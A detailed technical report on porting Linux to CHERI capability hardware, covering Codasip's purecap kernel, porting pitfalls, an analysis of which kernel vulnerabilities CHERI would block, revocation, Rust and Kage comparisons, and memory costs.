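In October 2024, Codasip (2024) announced that it had donated a software development kit with a Linux kernel to the CHERI Alliance, and that the Alliance would make it freely available on GitHub. In April 2025, the team still listed publishing the kernel repository as a next step, and in June The Good Penguin found the kit only partly published. By late August, according to Edge, the Alliance's repository had a kernel based on Linux 6.10. The Capable Hub, a non-profit engineering group with Codasip on its board, dates the open-source release to the end of 2025.

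*CHERI Linux* (Shaw, 2025) gave the most detailed account of the kernel in April 2025. The kernel was then at version 6.10, and the whole software stack was purecap, from the boot firmware to the programs. The team's initial goals were to make the kernel work and to give it spatial safety. Its changes added 115,253 lines and removed 17,312 across 4,133 files.

By then the kernel compiled with nearly every option enabled, though Shaw cautioned that this did not mean the team had tested all of it. Several drivers were still disabled, as were all or part of some major features, including loadable modules, eBPF and virtualisation. On real hardware, the team was making progress with PCIe, USB, wired and wireless networking, audio and graphics.

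Two thirds of the standard tests in the Linux Test Project passed. It is hard to tell from this how many bugs the kernel had, because some tests probably failed because features were missing, and others may have failed because of errors in the tests themselves. Brodsky had run into such errors on Morello. For comparison, CheriBSD's purecap programs passed 90% of FreeBSD's test suite in 2019, but those were different tests, run on a hybrid kernel. In August 2025, Shaw said the results were "looking pretty reasonable" but that some tests still failed.

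### Recurring problems in kernel code

Kernel code often depends on how a pointer is stored, which leads to the same few problems in each port.

#### Pointers stored as integers

Linux keeps many kinds of data in red-black trees, which stay balanced by marking each node red or black. This is a node, slightly simplified, and the code that finds its parent:

```c
struct rb_node {
    unsigned long   __rb_parent_color;
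    struct rb_node *rb_right;
    struct rb_node *rb_left;
};

parent = (struct rb_node *)(node->__rb_parent_color & ~3);
```

The first field holds both the parent's address and the node's colour. Nodes always start at a multiple of 8, so the lowest bits of their addresses are zero and Linux can store the colour there. Linux clears those bits to get the parent's address.

On CHERI, the `unsigned long` holds only the parent's address and the colour. The code still produces the right address, but the result is not a valid pointer. The processor faults only when the kernel tries to read the parent node. This may be long after the assignment that lost the capability, so the mistake can be hard to find.

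The fix is to declare the field as `uintptr_t`, which can hold a whole capability. Clearing the low bits then changes the address but leaves the bounds and tag unchanged. According to Watson and colleagues, only this type and its signed version, `intptr_t`, keep a pointer usable.

Almatary and colleagues found the same problem in radix trees, maple trees, page allocation and file handling. They changed the common system-call entry macros from `long` to a type that can hold a pointer, but the `ioctl` handlers still declared their argument as `long`, so they had to change those too. They called this "a bit disruptive", although their small kernel had far fewer drivers than a server would need.

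#### Size and alignment

The tree node above grows from 24 bytes to 48, because each of its three fields becomes a capability. Most code adapts by itself when the compiler recalculates the layout, but some structures have sizes that a programmer worked out by hand:

```c
struct entry {
    void *data;
    u32   len;
    char  pad[52];      /* 8 + 4 + 52 = 64 bytes */
};
```

With 16-byte pointers, the fields take 72 bytes. The compiler rounds this up to 80 so that the pointers in every entry of an array start at a multiple of 16. Any code that assumes 64-byte entries will compute the wrong address for the next one. The programmer can reduce the padding to 44 bytes or, better, have the compiler calculate it from `sizeof(void *)`. Almatary and colleagues had to adjust reserved fields of this kind in several structures.

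Code that copies or stores pointers must also respect alignment, because memory has one tag for each aligned 16-byte slot. A capability cannot keep its tag at an address that is only a multiple of 8, and a copy routine that moves 8 bytes at a time loses the tags even if it copies every data bit. The MMU-less port therefore needed its own versions of `memcpy` and `memmove`.

Optimised string functions cause a related problem because they often read 8 bytes at a time to find the terminating zero quickly. The string "hi" takes up 3 bytes including its zero, so the first read goes 5 bytes too far. On ordinary computers, this works as long as the extra bytes are on the same page. On CHERI, the read faults if the pointer's bounds end with the string. Almatary and colleagues changed these functions to read one byte at a time, which is safe but slow. Codasip has since written faster versions.

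#### container_of

Linux often places a list node inside a larger object and then has to find the object from the node. It does this with a macro called `container_of`:

```c
struct job {
    char name[32];
    struct list_head link;          /* next and previous */
    void (*done)(struct job *);
};

struct job *j = container_of(pos, struct job, link);
```

Here `pos` points to the `link` field of a job. The macro subtracts 32 bytes, the distance from the start of the structure to `link`, and returns a pointer to the job. This works on CHERI with the compiler's normal settings because a pointer to a field has the bounds of the whole object, so `pos` may access all 80 bytes of the job.

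The same loose bounds let a write past the end of `name` reach `link` and `done`. If an attacker overwrites the function pointer `done` with data, the write clears its tag and the processor faults when the kernel tries to call it. An ordinary number stored after `name`, such as a length or a user ID, would have no such protection.

The compiler can set narrower bounds for each field, known as sub-object bounds. These would catch the overrun of `name` but break `container_of`, because a pointer to `link` would cover only the 32 bytes of that field and the kernel could no longer use it to reach the rest of the job.

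Almatary and colleagues did not try sub-object bounds on Linux, but they report that CheriBSD's kernel uses them and that this pattern caused most of the trouble there. CheriBSD's developers solved the problem by marking the fields that need wider bounds. Li and colleagues point out that each such exception leaves some room for an overrun. In April 2025, Codasip listed sub-object bounds as future work.

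#### Pointers made from physical addresses

A kernel sometimes has to turn a number into a pointer, even if all its code follows the rules for `uintptr_t`. This happens most often with physical addresses, which the kernel needs for page tables and for devices that access memory directly. Linux normally keeps physical memory mapped in one large region, so it can convert between the two kinds of address with simple arithmetic:

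```c
phys_addr_t pa = virt_to_phys(buf);    /* buf covers 64 bytes */
void *p = phys_to_virt(pa);            /* how many should p cover? */
```

The first line is harmless because a physical address is only a number. The second has to produce a valid capability, but `pa` doesn't include the buffer's size. `phys_to_virt` therefore has to derive the pointer from a capability for the whole region, with bounds that can only be a guess. If the bounds cover the whole region, an overrun through `p` could reach any program's memory.

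Shaw gave `virt_to_phys` as an example of code where the team has to generate bounds, and said the team was trying to make them as small as possible. CheriBSD's kernel has the same difficulty. Li and colleagues found that its `PHYS_TO_DMAP` macro returns a capability for all of physical memory. A more restrictive version covers a single 4 KiB page, which is still 64 times the size of a 64-byte buffer. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker who finds a flaw in the surrounding code might obtain and misuse one of these capabilities.

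Setting bounds is easier when the kernel knows the size of the memory a pointer refers to. To control a device, a driver needs a pointer to the device's registers, and on many RISC-V systems the kernel gets their address and length from a table called the device tree. Almatary and colleagues used that length to set the bounds. Their program loader also had to create capabilities while loading a program, because the standard file format stores addresses as plain numbers.

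So all purecap kernels do some of what the Alliance objected to in Huawei's port. The important questions are how often they do it and how wide the resulting bounds are, but Shaw's status report has no figures for either in Codasip's kernel. Without those figures, knowing that every pointer is a capability doesn't show how tightly each one limits access.

### Comparing the line counts

CheriBSD's developers changed 16,850 lines for their purecap kernel, about a seventh of the number that Codasip added to Linux. This does not mean that Linux is seven times harder to port, because the counts cover different things:

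| Kernel | Reported change | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| MMU-less Linux 6.1 | 3,346 lines added, 1,796 removed | A minimal kernel, including module compartments |
| Codasip's Linux 6.10 | 115,253 lines added, 17,312 removed | A kernel with nearly every option turned on |
| CheriBSD's purecap kernel | 16,850 lines changed | The purecap work on a kernel that already supported purecap programs |

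According to Li and colleagues, CheriBSD's move to a purecap kernel took only 7 months, but it followed about seven years of work on a hybrid one. By then the team had converted the system calls and much of the code that handles user pointers. Codasip's count probably also includes this kind of work, because its engineers started from Arm's hybrid kernel and Shaw appears to have compared the result with ordinary Linux. The count also includes support, which Codasip planned to remove, for older drafts of the RISC-V CHERI specification.

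The types of change also differ. When a developer replaces `unsigned long` with `uintptr_t`, a diff counts one line removed and one added. Codasip removed only 17,312 lines, so at least 97,941 of the lines it added must be new code or data, such as files for new hardware, rather than corrections to existing lines. Shaw did not break down the total, so the number of porting fixes could be close to CheriBSD's or well above it.

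Even the larger count is small next to Linux as a whole. Li and colleagues put version 6.17 at over 40 million lines, so Codasip's additions come to about 0.3% of a kernel that size. They also found that drivers, which make up about 70% of such a kernel, often needed only a couple of changed lines each in CheriBSD. But developers still have to find those lines, which is harder on Linux because it widely uses `long` for pointers.

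### From Linux 6.16 to 6.18 and new processors

Codasip's team got a purecap version 6.16 kernel running in August 2025. Shaw had already described the 6.10 stack as purecap that April, so the August work was probably a move to a newer version of Linux, though Edge's report could give the impression that the kernel first became purecap then. The programs around the kernel were still fairly basic at that stage. They used the musl C library, with no glibc yet, and the graphics ran on what Shaw called a "rather dated" version of the X11 window system.

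#### Building it from public code

By December 2025, outsiders could build the kernel. The Capable Hub's *Getting started with CHERI Linux on RISC-V* gives instructions for the compiler, firmware, emulator and kernel, and lists exact versions that work together. The resulting Linux 6.16 kernel boots in QEMU. One of its first messages shows the kernel's root capability, which covers the full 64-bit address space.

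About 11 seconds later, the kernel stops because the example provides no file system and no programs to run. Codasip had only just published its version of musl when The Capable Hub wrote the guide. Developers could now assemble a complete system, but no one had yet listed which versions of the parts worked together. The Capable Hub suggested a common kit, with fixed versions of the compiler and C library, that other projects could build on.

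The newest version The Capable Hub lists is a branch based on Linux 6.18, dated 26 January 2026. It can run some existing 64-bit RISC-V programs unchanged, but some driver `ioctl` commands still lack the conversion code such programs need. The branch is still in development, and its developers may rewrite its history at any time, so others can't rely on it as a release.

By March 2026, the work had turned to the software around the kernel. Murray (2026), in *The Capable Hub*, reported that the group had extended its embedded Linux distribution to run programs in ordinary integer mode alongside purecap ones. The group was also adding the PostgreSQL database, using patches from the Cambridge project.

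#### Running on more than one design

Other groups have started to use the kernel. *Poster highlights* (Eftimakis, November 2025) describes a demonstration in which CHERI Linux and CheriBSD ran side by side as virtual machines on CHERI-seL4, a version of the small, security-focused seL4 kernel. CHERI protected memory within each virtual machine, and seL4 kept the two apart.

Codasip develops its kernel alongside its own X730 processor, but the kernel now also runs on a separate open-source design called CVA6. Woodruff (2026) reported this in March 2026 in *CVA6 CHERI Performance*, after Capabilities Limited had updated the design to a draft of the RISC-V standard for CHERI. The Capable Hub has an automated test that loads CVA6 onto a reconfigurable chip, boots Linux and checks that it reaches a command prompt. The test detects changes that stop the system from starting, but not most other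 errors.

Murray also listed work in progress on syzkaller, a tool that looks for kernel bugs by making large numbers of unusual system calls. It should be especially useful on a purecap kernel, because the processor would often stop at an overrun that might corrupt memory unnoticed on an ordinary kernel without extra checks.

#### Differences from CheriBSD

Programs that run on CheriBSD may need changes to run on CHERI Linux. If a program breaks a capability's limits, CheriBSD sends it a dedicated signal, `SIGPROT`, while Linux sends `SIGSEGV`, the signal it has always used for bad memory accesses. In *Portable CHERI OS APIs*, Metzger and Davis (2026) list this among several differences they want to remove. The two systems also return different error codes, and CHERI Linux lacks some capability-related `mmap` flags.

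#### Measuring what the kernel does

Better tools have made it easier to study the kernel as it runs. Shaw (2026) reported in *CHERI performance (continued...)* that the profiler `perf` now works with the X730's hardware counters. In one run of `mcf`, a benchmark that uses many pointers, `perf` counted 62 million loads of capabilities and 50 million other loads. Stores of capabilities outnumbered other stores by more than three to one.

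Codasip also plans a kernel module that will take snapshots of the capabilities in memory. Shaw wants to use the snapshots to see where programs keep capabilities and for how long, as part of a study of how Linux could revoke them efficiently.

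## How much capabilities would protect the kernel

A purecap kernel faults when code accesses memory outside an object, but many kernel flaws involve no such access. Li and colleagues at the University of Utah judged whether CHERI would have blocked each of 439 published vulnerabilities in Linux and FreeBSD, and presented the results in 2025 at ACSAC, a computer security conference.

The cases come from the CVE database, the public catalogue of software flaws, which held more than 314,000 entries by March 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *A new analysis of CVE vulnerabilities*).

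### Sorting 439 flaws

Li and colleagues started with FreeBSD because CheriBSD was the first full-featured kernel to run in purecap form. But FreeBSD had only 101 published kernel vulnerabilities in 11 years, so they added 338 from Linux. They drew 100 of those at random from 2025 and took another 234, all in device drivers, from an earlier study of theirs on Rust in the Linux kernel. The paper does not account for the remaining four.

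At least two people read each case and recorded its cause (the mistake in the code) and its manifestation (what goes wrong as a result). In one FreeBSD case, a driver for USB network adapters trusted the packet length the device reported. The cause was a missing input check, and the manifestation was a write past the end of the packet buffer. CHERI stops the write even though the check is still missing, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the manifestation.

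Each case got two verdicts, one for a kernel with revocation and one for a kernel without it. These are the Linux results:

| What goes wrong | Linux cases | Blocked without revocation | Blocked with revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object's bounds | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Use of an invalid pointer | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Use after free | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Resource leak | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Code never gives up the processor | 23 | 0 | 0 |
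| Other departure from intended behaviour | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Use of uninitialised memory | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Double free | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Exception or deliberate kernel halt | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong permission check | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 338 | 127 (38%) | 223 (66%) |

The 127 cases consist of 67 out-of-bounds accesses and 60 invalid pointers, and the 96 uses after free bring the total to 223. In the paper's tables, 267 of the 439 cases across both systems are blocked with revocation (61%) and 154 without it (35%). The text gives 264 instead of 267 in one place, but the table's rows add up to 267.

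FreeBSD does worse, at 44% with revocation and 27% without. About a quarter of its cases are permission errors, compared with 3% for Linux, and none of FreeBSD's cases involve invalid pointers.

#### Which percentage to use

Most of the Linux cases are driver bugs, which raise the average. The paper reports results for the 234 driver cases separately, and subtracting them leaves 104 cases, nearly all from the random 2025 sample. A purecap kernel would block 57 of these with revocation (55%) and 38 without (37%). For Linux as a whole, 55% is probably a better estimate than 66%, though with so few cases the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Excluding drivers hardly changes the figure without revocation. Use after free accounts for a third of the driver cases but less than a fifth of the rest, so revocation matters most for drivers.

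The 60 invalid pointers also need a closer look. Here is one of the paper's examples, shortened, from a driver that reads a device's stored settings:

```c
data = kzalloc(len, GFP_KERNEL);    /* NULL if memory runs out */
memcpy_fromio(data, priv->base, len);
data[len - 1] = '\0';
```

If the allocation fails, `data` is a null pointer, which is not a valid capability. The copy therefore faults on a CHERI kernel, and the study counts the case as blocked. But the copy would normally fault on ordinary Linux too, because nothing is mapped at address zero, and in those cases CHERI replaces one crash with another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such bugs often end in a page fault and that null is the most common invalid pointer.

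Leaving out all 60 would lower the Linux figures to 67 cases (20%) without revocation and 163 (48%) with it. These figures are too low, because some invalid pointers do lead to memory that an attacker can use. CHERI's real contribution is between these figures and the published ones.

In the study, a flaw is "blocked" if an attacker cannot use it to read or change memory. A CHERI fault inside the kernel may still crash the whole system. The study counts such a crash as a success, although it counts a flaw that halts the kernel directly as a failure.

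The study, however, gives every flaw the same weight. A leak that slowly uses up memory counts as much in the total as a flaw that lets an attacker read and write kernel memory and so gain full control. Li and colleagues point out that CHERI blocks the second kind, which is the most severe.

#### Mistakes behind the flaws

How much revocation helps depends on the cause of the bug. In 64 cases in the Linux set, the kernel failed to check input from a program, a device or the network. CHERI would block 56 of them with or without revocation, because most end in an out-of-bounds access.

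Race conditions occur when two threads, or a thread and an interrupt, use the same data in an order that causes an error. Typically, one thread frees an object while another is still using it. Of the 60 Linux cases, a purecap kernel would block 48 with revocation but only 6 without it.

### Why revocation is hard inside a kernel

No purecap Linux kernel has revocation, so 127 is the figure that applies today. Adding revocation to the kernel would be harder than adding it for programs, partly because of how the sweep for old capabilities works.

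The first designs stopped every thread in the program for the whole sweep. Newer ones let the program run during the sweep. If a thread loads a capability from a page that the sweep has not reached, the processor raises a fault so that the system can check the capability first. The system still has to pause all the threads briefly, because their registers may hold old capabilities. It also has to wait for any system calls that are using the program's capabilities.

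In the kernel, "all the threads in the program" means everything running on the machine. Li and colleagues also stress how often kernels allocate and free memory. Linux's network code allocates memory for every packet. A server that handled a million packets a second and freed a 2 KB buffer for each would put about 2 GB into quarantine every second, so it would have to sweep constantly or run short of memory. The extra faults on capability loads would also slow down this code. Li and colleagues conclude that it is "not yet clear" whether a practical scheme is possible.

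Kernel allocators also come in layers. *PoisonCap* (2026), which proposes hardware support for revocation across several levels of allocation, gives FreeBSD's as an example. One allocator hands out small objects, another manages ranges of addresses and a third manages whole mappings. After the kernel frees an object, the first allocator may return its page to the layer below, which may then give the page to an unrelated part of the kernel. An old capability can survive at any of these steps. *PoisonCap* suggests that its method could extend to kernels but leaves that for future work.

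#### Whether CheriBSD has managed it

The CHERI Alliance said in its Linux roadmap that work on temporal safety for the kernel heap was planned for CheriBSD "over the coming year", and that Linux would want to copy it. There is no sign that CheriBSD has it yet. The release notes for CheriBSD (2026), dated 24 July, do not list kernel revocation among the new features.

FreeBSD's plans don't include temporal safety for the kernel either. Davis described the goal for FreeBSD 16 as a kernel with spatial safety and programs with both spatial and heap temporal safety. The heap temporal safety patches are due between March and June 2027. In June 2026, Davis marked which of FreeBSD's latest security advisories CHERI would fix, including flaws that need temporal safety, which it would fix only "hypothetically".

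#### Use after free without revocation

Even without revocation, capabilities make use-after-free bugs somewhat harder to exploit. Suppose a driver frees a 64-byte object but keeps a pointer to it, and the kernel gives the same memory to another subsystem. The driver can still read and change those 64 bytes, which may include another user's data. But the pointer keeps its old bounds, so the driver can't use it to access memory outside them.

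Attackers often exploit such a bug by filling the reused memory with a forged object that contains pointers of their choice. On a purecap kernel, forged pointers have no tags, so the kernel faults when it uses them. An attacker would have to use the object's non-pointer data or valid capabilities that already exist. The study still records these cases as "not blocked", which is reasonable because a changed user ID may be all an attacker needs.

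Revocation covers only the heap, so some pointers to freed memory would survive it. Linux can load and unload modules while it runs, and unloading one frees the memory that held its global variables. Li and colleagues describe a video driver that left a delayed task scheduled after its module was unloaded, so the task later used the module's freed data. They still count all 96 Linux use-after-free bugs as blocked, so the total of 223 may be slightly too high.

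### What CHERI would not block

In the remaining 115 Linux cases, either every access goes through a valid capability or the problem is not memory access.

A missing permission check is the clearest example. The Linux driver for Ceph network storage let any root process add or remove storage devices, even if the process had given up its administrative privileges. The fix was to add two lines:

```c
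if (!capable(CAP_SYS_ADMIN))
        return -EPERM;
```

`CAP_SYS_ADMIN` is a Linux privilege, not a CHERI capability. The faulty driver used every pointer correctly but performed an operation it should have refused, and the processor cannot detect that kind of error.

Deadlocks and endless loops can occur while every memory access stays in bounds, so capability bounds checks would not stop them. A thread can deadlock by trying to take a lock it already holds, and two threads can deadlock by taking the same locks in different orders. In FreeBSD's code for encrypted network traffic, a loop moved forward by a length it read from the packet, so a length of zero made it run forever.

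In a double free, code returns the same block to the allocator twice. The allocator may then assign the block to two owners, each with a valid capability, so the allocator itself has to detect the error. According to Davis, recent versions of CheriBSD's userspace allocator stop the program at the second free. A Linux kernel could have a similar check, so software could catch some of these 14 cases regardless of the hardware.

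In a leak, by contrast, the code never frees the memory. An attacker who can trigger a leak repeatedly can use up the machine's memory. Linux relies heavily on reference counts, which record how many users an object has, and forgetting to lower one is enough to cause a leak.

Uninitialised memory is a block or structure that the kernel gives out while it still holds what its last user wrote there. Neither Linux nor FreeBSD clears every allocation by default, because that takes time. Even if code sets every field of a structure, the unused gaps between the fields, to which Bergmann objected in PCuABI, can leak old data. Revocation would invalidate any old heap pointers in the leftover data, but it would not hide passwords or keys.

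### Weak spots inside a purecap kernel

The study's verdicts assume that each capability has the right bounds. The kernel sets many of those bounds, and a mistake in setting one weakens any protection that relies on it.

All the kernel's capabilities derive from a few root capabilities, which CheriBSD sets up early in the boot process. Together, these give access to all kernel and user memory and can create the sealed capabilities that mark where a function may begin. The code that derives smaller capabilities from them therefore has to be correct. For instance, when CheriBSD starts a program, it copies the program's path to the new stack and makes a capability whose bounds come from the length of that path. If an attacker could influence the length in code like this, the hardware would enforce the wrong bounds. Li and colleagues call such errors hypothetical and found none in their data.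 FreeBSD's virtual machine monitor, bhyve, also keeps its own root capabilities.

The direct map, the region where the kernel keeps all physical memory mapped, is a more concrete problem. CheriBSD's `PHYS_TO_DMAP` macro returns a capability for the whole region. Li and colleagues counted 401 uses of the macro, of which developers had converted only 107 to the version limited to one page. Linux has the same kind of map.

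`container_of` can cause errors even when a pointer's bounds are what the developers intended, because the macro doesn't check that the surrounding object is the one the programmer had in mind. In 2023, Linux's `tap` driver, which virtual machines use for networking, passed a socket structure to a setup function written for sockets inside a different larger structure, so the function read the owner's user ID from the wrong place. Li and colleagues judged that CHERI would not catch this, because a pointer to the socket has to cover the surrounding object for `container_of` to work.

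CHERI's protection of return addresses also has a gap. The kernel seals them, so overwriting one with data makes it useless. But an attacker who can make the kernel copy one valid sealed capability over another could redirect a return to a different valid address. This is much harder than the usual attack, where the attacker can overwrite the return address with any number.

### Compared with rewriting drivers in Rust

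Kernel developers have another way to get memory safety, which is to write new code in Rust. The Rust compiler tracks who owns each object and rejects most code that could use it after it is gone. Because Li and colleagues had already judged 234 driver vulnerabilities for Rust, they could run the same cases against CHERI:

| What goes wrong | Driver cases | CHERI without revocation | CHERI with revocation | Rust |
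|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access | 49 | 49 | 49 | 45 |
| Use after free | 77 | 0 | 77 | 75 |
| Invalid pointer | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Resource leak | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Double free | 13 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Uninitialised memory | 11 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Everything else | 30 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 234 | 89 | 166 | 198 |

This is about 70% for CHERI with revocation and 84% for Rust. Without revocation, CHERI's figure drops to 38%, so today the gap is about 46 percentage points rather than 14.

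Rust does better on bugs such as leaks and double frees, because its ownership rules make the programmer deal with the problem before the code compiles. CHERI does better in six cases where the design was wrong. In one, a USB driver kept using stored data about a device after someone had unplugged it. Li and colleagues thought a Rust version would probably contain the same mistake, because the error is in how the driver interacts with the hardware. On CHERI with revocation, the driver would fault when it used the old pointer.

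The Rust figure holds only if someone has rewritten the driver and fixed the bugs that the compiler exposed, and if the build turns on Rust's integer overflow checks, which release builds often leave off. The Rust column also counts a crash as a mitigation, as the CHERI column does. For one divide-by-zero bug, the mitigation is a controlled panic.

A Rust port means rewriting each driver, whereas most of CheriBSD's drivers needed only small changes. DARPA's TRACTOR programme aims to translate C to Rust automatically, which would change this comparison if it succeeds. Edge reports that Shaw, when asked about it in August 2025, doubted that AI techniques would be reliable enough for every kind of program.

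The two methods can also work together. Rust code in a kernel needs some sections marked `unsafe`, where the compiler's guarantees don't hold, and a mistake there can overwrite any memory. On CHERI hardware, the pointers in those sections would still have bounds. Eftimakis's list of CHERI work on show in November 2025 includes an updated Rust compiler for Morello from Mark Batty's team at the University of Kent.

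### The 87% claim

CHERI's supporters sometimes quote a much higher figure. In his August 2025 talk, Shaw said a 2022 analysis had found that CHERI could mitigate 87% of high-severity Linux kernel vulnerabilities. That analysis counted different things from the Utah study, so the 87% isn't directly comparable with the Utah study's 38% or 66%.

According to Edge, the 87% covers flaws that "either memory safety or compartmentalization" could mitigate. The figure appears to come from a count of 508 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical or high over five years. In that count, compartmentalization, which separates parts of the kernel from each other, would have helped with more flaws than memory safety would. The Utah study does not count the protection that compartmentalization would add.

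The 2022 analysis also took only severe flaws, whereas the Utah sample includes many that merely crash or stall a machine. Linux's developers now assign CVE numbers themselves, and to a much wider range of bugs than before, so a random sample from 2025 contains more minor ones. "Mitigated" is also a weaker standard than "blocked", because a compartment can mitigate a flaw by limiting what the attacker gains, even if the attack inside the compartment succeeds.

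The 87% figure applies to a Linux kernel with full memory safety and working compartments, which no one has built. Codasip's kernel has only spatial safety. Quoting the figure as the benefit of compiling Linux in purecap form would be misleading.

### Attacks on a running kernel

Li and colleagues worked from vulnerability reports and source code without running any attacks. This let them cover hundreds of cases, but it cannot show whether a real kernel sets the bounds they assume, what happens after a fault, or whether an attacker could reach the same goal by another route.

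*CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) describes a practical test against one kernel flaw, a stack overflow that a large language model found in FreeBSD's code for authenticating remote procedure calls. On ordinary FreeBSD, an attacker could use the flaw over the network to run code in the kernel. CheriBSD contains the same code, so a researcher at Cambridge studied the public exploits and wrote a program that performs their first step, the overflow. On CheriBSD, the processor raised a bounds fault before the overflow changed any memory.

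The kernel then stopped, and the machine would have to reboot. Davis describes this as turning remote code execution into denial of service, which lowers the flaw's severity from critical to high. For a cluster that holds valuable model weights, a reboot is far better than an attacker running code in the kernel. But an attacker who could repeat the request could keep the server offline.

This is the result the study would lead us to expect for this kind of flaw. A stack buffer overflow is also about the easiest case for CHERI, because the compiler knows the buffer's exact size. A harder test would use a pointer from the direct map or a freed kernel object.

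Davis also describes a broader experiment with nginx, a widely used web server. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in automatic bug-finding, had planted 14 memory-safety flaws in it. The people who planted them did not know about CHERI, and the CHERI team had not known about their work. One flaw was in a feature that doesn't exist on FreeBSD. CHERI mitigated the other 13 but trapped only ten of them.

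The three bugs that did not trap were uses after free. The program read freed memory while it was still in quarantine, so nothing faulted, and the team had to study the code to establish that an attacker could not exploit the bug. In one case some information could still leak, which a simple yes or no for "use after free" would not show.

Another planted flaw overran a field inside a larger object. The supplied input ran past the whole object, which CHERI catches. The team found that a smaller overrun could stay inside the object and still be exploitable, and noted that sub-object bounds would protect better. Codasip's kernel lacked such bounds when Shaw described it in April 2025, so an attacker who carefully chose the length of the overrun might still exploit some of the 67 out-of-bounds cases in the Utah study.

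All this was on CheriBSD, and nginx is an ordinary program that benefits from revocation. A similar set of attacks on purecap Linux would be more useful than another round of classification. The syzkaller work that Murray described could help produce such attacks.

### Compartments inside the kernel

Even a perfectly memory-safe kernel gives each driver far more authority than it needs. A network driver, for example, can call almost any kernel function. Compartments would limit the driver to its own memory and a set of approved calls, and might let the kernel shut down a faulty part and keep running. Davis suggests that the authentication code in the FreeBSD case could one day fail without stopping the rest of the kernel, and calls this an area of active research.

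Compartments would not contain every bug that memory safety misses. The Ceph driver that skipped a permission check used authority it legitimately had and would still have inside a compartment. A driver that never releases a shared lock would still stall any code waiting for that lock.

#### Work on CheriBSD and Linux

CheriBSD has an early prototype of kernel compartments on Morello, according to the CHERI Alliance. Konrad Witaszczyk of Cambridge presented a poster on the subject in November 2025. The July 2026 release notes do not list kernel compartments as a feature, and Davis's plan for FreeBSD 16 includes compartments only in programs.

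The only working example of kernel compartments on Linux is the port by Almatary and colleagues for processors without an MMU, and it can confine simple modules. The port may not have a long future. At Shaw's talk, an audience member said Arnd Bergmann expected Linux to drop support for such processors in about 2028. The Alliance's roadmap classes kernel compartments as research and says they may not be a short-term engineering goal for CHERI Linux, but that developers should keep them in mind when designing the kernel's memory safety.

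Codasip planned to start by compartmentalising libraries in ordinary programs, which CheriBSD's developers already understand fairly well, and then to look at kernel modules. Shaw admitted that modules were tricky because they "have to have quite a lot of access within the main kernel". A file system module, for example, shares data structures with the page cache and the scheduler. If the kernel gives it capabilities for all of those structures, the compartment protects very little.

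Elena Reshetova, an organiser of the 2025 Linux Security Summit Europe, thought compartments were the more interesting half of CHERI but asked whether it made sense to pursue them for Linux. She said nobody had considered them in the kernel's design, so adding them would be "a pretty fundamental change". Shaw agreed that it would be very challenging. He cited HAKC, a research project that uses other hardware features to divide the Linux kernel into compartments, as a reason to think it "at least to some extent achievable".

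Her doubt seems well founded. FreeBSD and Linux needed mostly mechanical changes to become purecap, but compartments require someone to decide what each part of the kernel may do and then make the kernel check everything a confined part sends back. A driver can pass a valid pointer along with a false length or an object in the wrong state, and capabilities don't detect either.

Results from ordinary programs also call for caution. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) showed that, on both systems, malicious code in one compartment of a program could reach another compartment's secrets, such as a private key. The weaknesses were in the software that sets up and supports the compartments, not in the CHERI hardware, and the paper proposes mitigations. CheriBSD's release notes describe its library compartments as "neither complete nor intended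 to be secure".

#### Kage, a rival that needs no new hardware

*Kage* (Yedidia, 2026), from Stanford University and Google, appeared in October 2026 with a similar aim. It describes a way to run Linux drivers in sandboxes on ordinary processors.

Kage has the compiler turn each driver into machine code that can read, write and jump only within the part of the kernel's address space set aside for its sandbox. A separate verifier checks the machine code and rejects any module that could break out. The kernel therefore doesn't have to trust the compiler or the driver's author, since the design is meant to withstand deliberately malicious code.

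The driver still runs at the kernel's privilege level and in the same address space, which keeps calls between the two fast. At each call, Kage automatically checks the arguments using type information that Linux already records about its functions. It also replaces pointers to kernel objects with opaque handles, which the driver can pass back to the kernel but cannot use to reach the objects. CHERI's sealed capabilities can do the same in hardware.

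Kage and a purecap kernel without compartments protect against different things. If a driver in a Kage sandbox overruns a buffer, it corrupts its own data, and an attacker may be able to take over the driver, but not the rest of the kernel. On the purecap kernel, the overrun faults and the attacker never gets control of the driver. But if the driver is malicious from the start, the purecap kernel does little to stop it. Kage does not protect against bugs in the core kernel, which stays outside the sandboxes.

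It is unclear how far Kage has progressed. According to the summary of Yedidia's talk, the prototype can sandbox "simple computational kernel modules", but access to device registers, shared buffers, direct memory access and interrupts is still to come. Whittaker (2026), in *Google's Kage Project Rethinks Linux Kernel Security With Isolated Device Drivers*, reports that early prototypes have already worked with NVMe storage, networking and Wi-Fi drivers. The summary may predate that work, but it is the more direct source. A driver without interrupts or direct memory access would be of little use in a server.

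On that reading, Kage is at about the same stage as module compartments in the MMU-less port. It aims to isolate USB and network drivers and possibly GPU drivers, which would matter a great deal for AI clusters. It can also improve one driver at a time on machines that operators already own, whereas CHERI compartments need new processors and a purecap kernel before anyone can confine the first driver.

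## The cost in speed, memory and chip area

CHERI slows programs down mainly because its pointers take up 16 bytes instead of 8. The checks add almost no time. Grisenthwaite and colleagues explain that Morello compares an address with its bounds while translating the address, and both operations finish at about the same time.

### Where the cost comes from

Take a node in a binary tree:

```c
struct node {
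    struct node *left;
    struct node *right;
    int          value;
};
```

On an ordinary 64-bit machine, a node with two pointers and a 4-byte field needs 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 bytes. The compiler pads it to 24 so that the next node in an array starts at a multiple of 8. In purecap code each pointer takes 16 bytes, so the node needs 16 + 16 + 4 = 36 bytes, which the compiler pads to 48, the next multiple of 16. A million nodes grow from 24 MB to 48 MB.

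Each Morello core has a 1 MiB second-level cache, which can hold about 43,700 of the ordinary nodes but only 21,800 of the purecap ones. A purecap program that walks a large tree therefore waits for slower memory more often. An array of a million integers contains no pointers, so it takes 4 MB either way.

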